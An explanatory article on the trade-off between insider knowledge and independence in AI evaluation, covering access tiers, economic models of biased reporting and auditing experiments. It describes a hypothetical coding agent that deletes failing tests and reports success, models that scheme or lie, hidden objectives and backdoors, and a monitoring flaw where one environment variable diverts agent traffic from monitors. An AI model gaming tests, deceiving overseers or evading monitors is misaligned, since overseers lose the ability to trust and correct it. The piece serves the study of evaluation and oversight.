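# Insider knowledge and independence in AI evaluation teams

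## Who evaluates AI systems, and what insider knowledge and independence mean

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards prevent harm. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the best performance yet achieved. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI evaluate their own models and use the results to help decide whether to release them. Nonprofits, government institutes, contractors and unaffiliated researchers evaluate the same models from outside, with or without the companies' help.

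The people who know an AI system best usually work for the company that sells it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements draw on inside access but lack the credibility of statements from people without a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have no conflict but too little access to judge the risk. Insider knowledge here means what an evaluator knows about a system and its maker that the public cannot see, including documents, code, data and unwritten know-how. Independence means having no financial, career, social or editorial ties that reward a particular finding.

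### What an evaluation involves

Capability tests are the most familiar part of AI evaluation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK government's AI Security Institute from before February 2025, describes several methods. Automated question sets take a few days to run. Agent tasks give the model software tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, domain experts probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as a search engine.

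A model can score low because it lacks the ability being tested or because the testers failed to bring that ability out. Much of the work is therefore elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on the task (fine-tuning), break its safeguards, or build software around it that lets it use tools and retry. They can also overestimate the model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

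Knowledge of the system first becomes useful in elicitation. The institute asks companies for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, a way to switch safety filters off, and permission to fine-tune. It also asks for regular technical talks with the staff who have the most experience with the model. Without these talks, an outsider has to rediscover tricks the company's own people already know.

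Most outsiders cannot run some tests even with a developer's full cooperation. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could fine-tune it to a dangerous level of capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do this. OpenAI ran the training itself, asked outside assessors to criticise the method, and changed it in response.

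Alignment tests ask what a model is inclined to do, and especially whether it would work against its developers. Apollo Research, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming suggest no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
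- Subversive reasoning would not go unnoticed.

Someone with only the finished model can work on the tests. Checking the claim about training requires training records, and checking the claim about internal use requires the company's logs.

Evaluators also review safeguards: the filters that block dangerous requests, the monitors that watch the company's own AI agents, and the permissions that limit what those agents can access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a pilot review in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's monitoring. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from their surroundings) could put an agent's traffic in the wrong category, where it was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific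 knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Finally, an evaluator may review a company's risk report, which is its written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Such a reviewer may run no tests. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence and suspects that the two need different skills. Buck also expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the relevant facts. If so, a reviewer mostly weighs material that the company chose to supply, and has to know enough about how such companies work to notice what is missing.

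### Who does the evaluating

An internal evaluator is an employee of the company whose system is being evaluated. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams typically assess both capabilities and mitigations, the two main stages of risk assessment, and third parties complement their work. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the company, and their positions differ greatly.

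| Evaluator | What it usually sees | What may pull on its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Nearly everything relevant, including unwritten know-how | Salary, shares, promotion, release dates |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract grants | Hope of the next contract |
| Rival company | The public product, unless the two firms agree on more | Gain from a bad result, or a shared interest in going easy |
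| Nonprofit | Often early versions of a model, sometimes internal documents | Funders, friends in the companies, fear of losing access |
| Government institute | Early versions of a model, sometimes classified information about threats | Politics, and goodwill where testing is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to what an employee sees | Daily contact with staff, access the company may be able to end |
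| Uninvited researcher or bounty hunter | The public product | Reputation or reward for finding flaws, fear of legal trouble |

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such arrangements in 2026, on different terms. A bounty hunter responds to a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in a system.

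One organisation can occupy several rows. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it has also tested models remotely and placed staff inside companies. External evaluators are not necessarily independent. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that third parties who need steady demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Government bodies avoid that dependence but require a lot of public resources. Researchers who test systems uninvited owe the company nothing, but they risk losing their access or facing legal threats, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

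### The parts of insider knowledge

A company can give outside evaluators some insider knowledge simply by granting them more access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also shows its internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, where an evaluator might see the probability the model gives each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on chosen data.

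They treat information about the model as a separate matter: its training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results, and the design of its safeguards. One does not replace the other. For example, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) is very hard to find from inputs and outputs, even with the full training dataset.

Familiarity is different because nobody can hand it over in documents. In the paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach security problems and where they believe existing systems are weak. Evaluators pick up tacit knowledge by working near those engineers, which takes longer than outsiders usually get. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according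 to the access taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

Insider knowledge is different from technical skill, though the two are often confused. An outsider may be as good as anyone in the company at writing attacks or reading training code. If a company's team finds more flaws than a visiting team, the reason may be its position inside the company or its more skilled staff, and a comparison that ignores skill cannot separate the two. In practice, skilled evaluators tend to have ties to AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI company staff and the evaluators those companies hire.

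### The parts of independence

Money is the most obvious tie between an evaluator and an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. These policies remove the most direct incentive to give a good result, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators will still want repeat business. Credit rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because they knew that a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

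Career ties are harder to see in a contract. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces people who move between evaluation groups, their boards, their funders and the AI companies. For example, the head of one evaluation group used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These job histories show that a motive could exist, but not whether anyone's findings changed.

Social ties and shared beliefs raise the same difficulty. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR cannot check Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism,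 a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. The effect of that tie is unclear, because friendship with a company's staff might make an evaluator lenient, while a shared fear of catastrophe might make the same evaluator severe.

Independence also depends on who chooses the questions. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Contributing to the test gave the Kenyan team no evident power to repeat or redirect it. An evaluator who answers only the questions a company sets is in a similar position, and can mislead the public even when the answers are honest.

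Control over publication is the last way a company can limit an evaluator's independence, and it can undo the independence the evaluator had at earlier stages. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to submit publications for its review and written approval. A redaction right is narrower, giving a company the contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's published report. Its effect depends partly on what the evaluator may say about the removed information. METR's report on four companies stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, so readers at least learn METR's opinion of text they cannot see.

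These ties can do damage even when the evaluator is honest. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, often without noticing. Capture happens when an overseer drifts towards the interests of those it oversees. Access can cause capture directly, because researchers who depend on a company's systems have reason to avoid findings that might lose them future access. Insider knowledge and independence are separate, but the way an evaluator gains one can weaken the other.

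### One fault, four evaluators

An evaluation team can have insider knowledge without independence, or independence without insider knowledge. In a hypothetical example, a company uses its model as a coding agent, and staff can start the agent with a long-memory setting that customers never get. The agent sometimes deletes failing tests and reports success, but only under that setting.

A university researcher with no ties to the company runs 3,000 tests through the public interface and finds nothing, because the fault never occurs in public sessions. If it had occurred at random in one public session in a thousand, 3,000 tests would have caught it with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. As it is, no number of public tests would catch it, and the researcher publishes a report that is accurate but misses the problem.

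An engineer who built an AI system's memory setting has enough insider knowledge to find a fault in it in an afternoon, but may not be independent enough to report it accurately. The engineer owns shares in the company and the launch is three weeks away, so the engineer describes the fault in an internal memo as a minor bug. A contractor who tests the public interface and hopes for a renewed contract has little insider knowledge or independence. An embedded evaluator who reads the agent logs and can publish without approval has both, though a few months of lunches with the engineer can weaken the evaluator's independence.

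### Where evidence can come from

The public learns of a fault in an AI system only if someone finds it and reports it. Definitions alone aren't enough to establish which step fails more often, or how much success at finding faults is worth giving up for better reporting, or the reverse. Researchers can use formal models to work out when an informed but biased evaluator beats a neutral one who knows less, but they have to assume the size of the bias. Experiments can vary access or incentives, mostly on small tasks with modest stakes. Accountants, bank examiners and aircraft certifiers have left decades of records from work with real stakes, though nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. Bug bounties show what people find without inside knowledge, and research on insider threats shows what colleagues overlook and what harm insiders can do with their access. The closest evidence is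 from cases where a company's team and outside reviewers judged the same AI model, but the two sides usually differ in skill, time and access all at once.

In a decisive study, researchers would plant known faults in frontier models and randomly assign evaluators different levels of access and different ties to the company. Companies have little reason to host such a study, and career and social ties are hard to assign. Embedded evaluation of a frontier developer's internal systems began only in March 2026, so its record is short.

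Published evaluations tend to disclose little about the evaluators themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from companies and third parties, dated 2023 to 2025, on how fully they disclosed nine features of the work. Scores ranged from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The two lowest averages were 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

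## Theory: when an informed but biased evaluator beats a neutral one who knows less

Economists have studied the trade-off between an evaluator's knowledge and neutrality for decades, mostly in accountants and expert advisers. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions, although Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, still find little agreement on what the term means. The definition applies easily to AI evaluation. It is mainly useful because it replaces a vague choice between knowledge and honesty with the probability that an evaluator finds a problem, multiplied by the probability that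 they report it once found.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

Suppose an insider finds 80% of a system's serious faults and reports half of them. The public learns of 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% of the faults. An outsider who finds 40% and reports 95% of those reveals 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%. With these invented numbers, the insider reveals only slightly more, and would reveal less than the outsider if they reported under 47.5% of what they found.

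If their errors are independent, hiring both evaluators reveals about 63% of the faults, much more than hiring either alone. The public misses a fault only when both evaluators fail to report it, which happens with probability 0.60 × 0.62 = 0.372.

It is generous to assume that the insider and outsider find faults independently, because people who use the same test sets and trained in the same places tend to miss the same things. Suppose the outsider finds only faults that the insider also finds. Both then know of 40% of the faults, and the probability that at least one of them reports such a fault is 1 − 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.975. The insider alone knows of another 40% and reports half of them. The share of faults reported drops modestly, to 0.39 + 0.20 = 0.59.

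Overlap between the two evaluators' reports is a bigger problem, because a second evaluator adds only the faults that the first would not have reported. An insider who expects outsiders to find the easy faults has little to lose by admitting them. If the half that the insider reports consists of exactly the faults the outsider would have found, the total falls back to 0.40 and the outsider adds nothing.

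A company could also give the outsider the insider's knowledge. Someone who finds 80% and still reports 95% of what they find delivers 0.76, which beats the independent pair. This embedded evaluator keeps the advantage as long as they report more than about 79% of their findings.

Learning about a client may itself make an evaluator somewhat less frank. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, describe DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business. Competing auditors therefore bid below cost to win the client and recover the money from higher profits in later years. The client can take those later profits away by leaving, which gives it leverage over the auditor who knows it best. DeAngelo argued that the auditor's other clients counter this leverage, because they might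 leave if they learned that the auditor had covered something up. A large firm therefore has more to lose from cheating for one client. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning curve to exist, and that the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering anything was vague. If DeAngelo's argument holds, the safeguard of having other clients is weaker in AI, where an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients.

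The two probabilities can also depend on each other. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) considers an expert who decides privately how much effort to put into studying a problem. In every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone), the expert passes on everything they know, because someone who planned to withhold a detail would have saved the effort of learning it. On this account, the insider who would have found 80% and buried half instead looks at half as much and reports all of it, so the public still gets 40%. But an embedded evaluator who later reads the insider's files will find no suppressed results, because the insider never ran the tests that would have produced them.

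DeAngelo's definition does not penalize false alarms or weigh breaches by severity, and both omissions matter for the comparison. An insider who reports only the minor half of their findings still scores 0.40.

### How much a biased expert can credibly say

In the arithmetic so far, an evaluator either reports a fault or stays silent. But many evaluation results are matters of degree, such as how often a safeguard fails, and an evaluator with a stake in the outcome can overstate or understate such a result without hiding it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of this kind of reporting. The model's simplest version, the uniform-quadratic case, gives exact numbers.

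Let θ be the failure rate of a safeguard, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. A reader, perhaps a regulator, chooses an estimate and suffers a loss equal to the square of the error. The insider knows θ exactly but wants the estimate to be lower by an amount b, the bias. The reader knows b and cannot check anything the insider says. (Crawford and Sobel's expert wants a higher estimate, not a lower one; the mathematics is a mirror image.)

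Exact, truthful reporting cannot be an equilibrium here. With b = 0.1, an insider who knows the rate is 0.50 would claim 0.40 to a reader who believes the report. A reader who expects this adds 0.10 back, so the insider claims 0.30, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the insider reveals only which of several intervals contains θ.

In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the lengths of the intervals. The reader responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. At a boundary θ between two intervals, the insider must be indifferent between the two messages, so the insider's preferred estimate, θ − b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the interval above the boundary has length u and the one below has length v, then u/2 + b = v/2 − b. This gives v = u + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one above it.

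This limits the number of messages, N. If the shortest interval has length ℓ, the N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N can be at most the largest integer for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

With b = 0.1, there are two messages, "above 70%" and "below 70%", which lead the reader to estimate the failure rate at 85% and 35% respectively. An insider who knows the rate is exactly 70% would like the reader to believe 60%, which is 25 points from either estimate. With b = 0.02, there are five messages, covering intervals of 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 percentage points, from the highest failure rates to the lowest. The insider can therefore report high failure rates quite precisely, but the most reassuring thing they can credibly say is that the rate is below 36%.

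The reader's expected loss is the uncertainty left inside the intervals. θ falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and the variance within it is L²/12, so the expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. Putting in the lengths gives

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

An honest outsider who replaces the insider cannot see θ but can run n pass/fail tests and report the results exactly. After k failures, the best estimate of θ is (k+1)/(n+2). Before any test, the variance of θ is 1/12 and every count of failures from 0 to n is equally likely, so the variance of the estimate is n/(12(n+2)). The tests reduce the variance of θ by this amount on average, leaving 1/(6(n+2)).

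| Insider's bias b | Distinguishable messages N | Reader's expected loss with the insider | Honest tests needed to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.00033 | 499 |

When the insider's bias b is 0.1, a neutral evaluator who runs four honest tests leaves the reader with a smaller expected squared error (1/36 ≈ 0.0278) than a perfectly informed insider does (0.0308). With only three tests, the error is larger (1/30 ≈ 0.0333). At b = 0.02, the neutral evaluator needs 24 tests to do better than the insider. At b = 0.25 or more, the reader should not believe anything the insider says, so even a single test is better.

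Insiders have the advantage when their bias is small because they have no sampling error. The reader loses information only by distrusting the insider, and this distrust fades as the bias shrinks. For a small bias b, the reader's loss with the insider is about b/3, and the outsider needs roughly 1/(2b) tests to match it. Halving the insider's bias therefore reduces the reader's loss by about as much as doubling the outsider's tests.

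Whether a biased insider beats a neutral outsider depends heavily on how much each test costs. An outsider with an automated question set can run thousands of trials, so only an almost unbiased insider could be as accurate. Two dozen expert red-team exercises or uplift studies may cost more than any outsider can afford, so a more biased insider could still do better there.

The comparison also favors the outsider by assuming that the tests measure the right thing. If the failure rates of a company's internal and public versions of a model differ by ten percentage points, and nobody tells the outsider, then the outsider's expected loss stays near 0.1² = 0.01 however many public tests they run. An insider with a bias of 0.02 does better than that, but one with a bias of 0.05 does not.

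However, the table assumes the best available equilibrium for the insider's case. Wolitzky points out that cheap talk, the economists' term for costless messages that can't be checked, always has another equilibrium in which the insider says nothing useful and the reader rightly ignores the message.

The reader's estimates in this model are right on average but imprecise, and the imprecision hurts the insider too. By Wolitzky's formula, the insider's expected loss is the reader's loss plus b². At b = 0.1, the insider's loss is 0.0408, and it would fall to 0.01 if the insider could commit to telling the truth. A company with a modest bias therefore has a selfish reason to invite checks that make its statements believable.

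A biased insider can answer some questions more reliably than others. Wolitzky works through an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so claims about overall quality are uninformative, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off as well. By the same logic, an employee who would never say honestly whether a company's safeguards are adequate may be a good source on which safeguard is weakest. This depends on the employee having no favourite among the safeguards.

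### Whether an outsider makes the insider say less

Adding an honest outsider to a biased insider can make estimates worse, although it helped in the find-and-report arithmetic. Moreno de Barreda (2024) gives an example in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*. The truth is 0, ½ or 1 with equal chances, and the expert wants the estimate to be a third too high. When the expert is the only source, they can credibly separate 0 from the two higher values, and the decision maker's expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042. Suppose the decision maker also gets an honest private signal that is right 70% of the time. Exaggerating is now safer for an expert who sees 0, because the signal will probably pull the estimate back towards the truth. The expert's messages stop carrying any information, and the expected loss rises to 6/85, or about 0.071. The decision maker would do better to promise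 not to look at the signal, but nobody would believe the promise, because looking always helps once the expert has spoken.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also finds settings in which a decision maker is worse off with more advisers or better outside information. But the result is not general. Moreno de Barreda discusses a related model by Lai in which the extra information always helps, and one by Olszewski in which the expert wants to look honest and the decision maker uses her own information to catch lies. The danger seems greatest when the outsider's evidence substitutes for the insider's and nobody uses it to check the insider's claims.

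The effect would also have to be very large to reverse the result of the earlier calculation, which assumed that the insider's reporting rate stayed at 50% when the outsider joined. The pair would do worse than the insider alone only if the insider cut that rate below about 4%.

### Collusion between the evaluator and the evaluated

Crawford and Sobel's expert has a fixed bias. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asks how an evaluator who starts with no bias might acquire one. In his model, a principal wants to know something about an agent's work, and a supervisor can observe it. In his running example, a worker makes parts, an engineer samples them for faults, and the owner sees only that the parts arrived.

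If the owner can see every payment, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and reward the worker according to the engineer's report. If the worker and the engineer can secretly trade favours, both gain when the engineer understates the number of faults. In the extreme case, where the owner observes only delivery, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would not hire an engineer. If the owner can later observe some result connected with quality, tying the engineer's pay to that result recovers part of the reports' value.

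Most of the favours Tirole describes are non-monetary, such as later jobs for officials who supervised a contractor, a quiet workshop for a foreman who defends his workers, and "mutual affection and respect". Courts don't enforce such bargains, so they depend on people dealing with each other repeatedly. The supervised party can also tell whether the supervisor is keeping the bargain because, unlike the principal, it knows what the supervisor saw.

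In AI evaluation, the roles are the public, the evaluator and the company. Tirole's solution for the easy case is a flat fee that doesn't depend on the result, like the one OpenAI offers its assessors. This doesn't address favours that no contract lists, such as access next year. For those, he suggests keeping relationships short. He gives the example of consulting firms, which are expensive and often limited in what they can see, but nearly free of hidden transfers. He admits that independent overseers are not foolproof either.

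A supervisor can also take a bribe not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it under some conditions, including cheap supervision. Thorough evaluation of a frontier model is not cheap, so the public has reason to ask which tests an evaluator chose not to run, as well as the results of those it ran.

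### Opposed advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that bias can also be useful when gathering evidence takes effort and the decision maker can reward people only according to the resulting decision. A single neutral investigator is hard to motivate under these conditions because finding strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision where it was, just as finding nothing would.

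Suppose, for illustration, that a search for evidence on either side succeeds with probability 0.4, and the decision changes only when evidence turns up on one side alone. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus when the decision changes gets it with probability 0.40 after searching one side, and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 after committing to search both, so the second search adds only 0.08. An advocate who earns the same bonus when their own side wins, and who faces an equally diligent opponent, raises their chance from 0 to 0.24 by searching. That is three times the neutral investigator's incentive to do the second search. *Partisan Advocates* extends this argument and finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

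Under this plan, a company team would argue that the model is safe, and a hostile team, paid for the faults it proves, would argue that it isn't. Each would conceal evidence that hurt its own case and rely on the other to find it. That works in a courtroom partly because each side can demand documents from the other. If the hostile team sees only the public product, it cannot find what the company team leaves out. Using advocates therefore removes the need for a neutral evaluator but makes it more important to give the critics access.

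### What the models leave out

These insiders all know the truth and decide what to say about it. Real evaluators may persuade themselves first, and experiments suggest that bias is often unconscious. An insider who sincerely believes the failure rate is 0.1 lower than it is will report a precise figure, and a reader who knows about the error can add 0.1 back. A reader who doesn't know suffers a loss of about 0.01, which is still less than the 0.0308 that the strategic insider with the same bias causes. But nobody publishes the size of an evaluator's self-deception, and if it varies from case to case, no single correction will remove it. Adding a constant to the answer also can't correct for the effect of self-deception on which tests people think are worth running.

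The basic model also leaves out reputation, which can make advice more or less honest. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews variants in which an expert who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who learns over repeated decisions how accurate an advocate has been, which weakens the advocate's temptation to distort. But *The Economics of Advice* (2011) cites a body of work in which advisers with purely professional motives distort their advice to look competent. Reputation also depends on the truth eventually coming out, because an undetected fault doesn't damage anyone's record.

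For practical purposes, the largest omission is verifiable evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Logs, transcripts and reproducible tests are closer to the second case. If readers know that a company holds such evidence, they will treat silence as a bad sign. The company with the best results publishes them. Readers assume that the silent companies have worse results, so the best of those publishes too, and this continues until only the worst stays silent. The process breaks down when readers cannot tell whether the evidence exists, so even an outsider who can confirm only that a company ran a certain test and kept the result may contribute a lot.

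These calculations treat an evaluator's bias as fixed, but relationships can change it. Suppose an evaluator gradually changes from the outsider of the first example into the insider. The share of faults they find rises steadily from 40% to 80%, while the share of those they report falls steadily from 95% to 50%. The share of all faults that gets reported rises from 38% to a peak of about 44% a little past halfway, when the evaluator finds 62% and reports 70% of those, and then falls to 40%. With these invented numbers, the best time to replace an embedded evaluator is well before they know as much as the insider. If they learn quickly and make friends slowly, the peak is higher and comes later.

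## Experiments on how much access and familiarity help an evaluator

The calculations so far assumed, without evidence, that an insider finds twice as many faults as an outsider. Researchers can measure the real gap by planting faults in a program or an AI model, giving evaluators different amounts of access, and counting the faults each one finds. These experiments cover only half of DeAngelo's definition, because they measure whether evaluators find faults but not whether they report them.

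### The argument over black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, a claim that most of the later experiments test. They liken a black-box auditor to someone judging software without reading its source code. No finite set of queries covers everything a user might type, so the auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and these guesses tend to miss backdoors and other rare failures. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, study the model's activations, or fine-tune it to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

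Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, data and the company's own test results, so that they can focus on what the company did not test.

One of their examples is a chatbot that might slant its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for a slant. Showing that the model's activations contained no information about the user's politics would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't slant its answers this way, because it would have nothing to base the slant on.

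mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone who audits algorithms commercially, rejects all five of the limitations that Casper and colleagues list. The author argues that an audit has to settle whether something is going wrong, such as an algorithm treating Black patients badly. Working out why is a job for the engineers who will fix it, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. The author also denies having to guess at inputs, because a black-box auditor can use historical records of how the system treated real people. But those records come from the company, sometimes because a regulator insists, so this auditor already sees more than the public does.

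Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence about the system. They also warned that very broad access can expose a company's secrets.

Much of this disagreement is about what an audit is for. Enough queries will reveal whether an algorithm discriminates, because the discrimination is in its outputs, but more of the same tests will not reveal that a model behaves well only when someone is testing it.

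### How far queries can replace access

Proposals to sort auditors into tiers of access usually assume that more access makes a better audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested that assumption in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied the probe's level of access to the model, its number of queries, and its number of parameters, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and each further level added one layer of activations, starting with the layer nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues trained probes 64 times at every combination of the three resources.

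Comparing combinations of queries and internal access that perform equally well gives an exchange rate between the two. Suppose a probe with 1,000 queries and no view of the internals does as well as one with 100 queries and a view of one layer. Seeing that layer would then give an auditor with 100 queries the same benefit as 900 more. There is no exchange rate if no number of queries makes up for the missing layer.

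Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. The second task was to detect substituted answers. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

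The fairness task measures the average error in the estimated gap. The other two tasks use AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Benefit of more access | Benefit of more data | Benefit of a bigger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
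| Substituted answers | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

The fairness result supports the blogger. A fairness gap is measured from a model's outputs, so an auditor who wants a better estimate should ask for more queries before asking for activations.

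For substituted answers, probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries they had, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. More access helped, but the average gains from all the levels of access add up to an AUROC of only about 0.69, so even a probe that saw every layer was often wrong.

In the lie task, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.90 on average, while probes with only 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92. On average, then, adding one layer helped more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Probes with both scored 0.98. The results differed between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers only on Mistral. A regulator who based an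 access rule on one model could easily get it wrong for the next.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds, the average score for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, probes on Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training transcripts made the results slightly worse on average, and more access made them worse for some kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes had learned the quirks of their training examples. Evaluators should give these failures more weight than the encouraging exchange rates, since they seldom know in advance what form a deception will take.

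A probe is a poor stand-in for an evaluation team. To learn to spot substitutions, the probes trained on about 1,050 similar classifiers with every dishonest answer marked, and no real evaluator has anything like that. A probe also can't follow up a surprising answer, read a design document or phone an engineer. Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because better methods might get more out of the same resources. (Their maps of the exchange rates show the best of 64 runs at each point, which pushes the other way.)

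### Auditing games

Human teams have done similar work in auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran one such game with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its training process scored it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

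This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. The comparison also can't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data.

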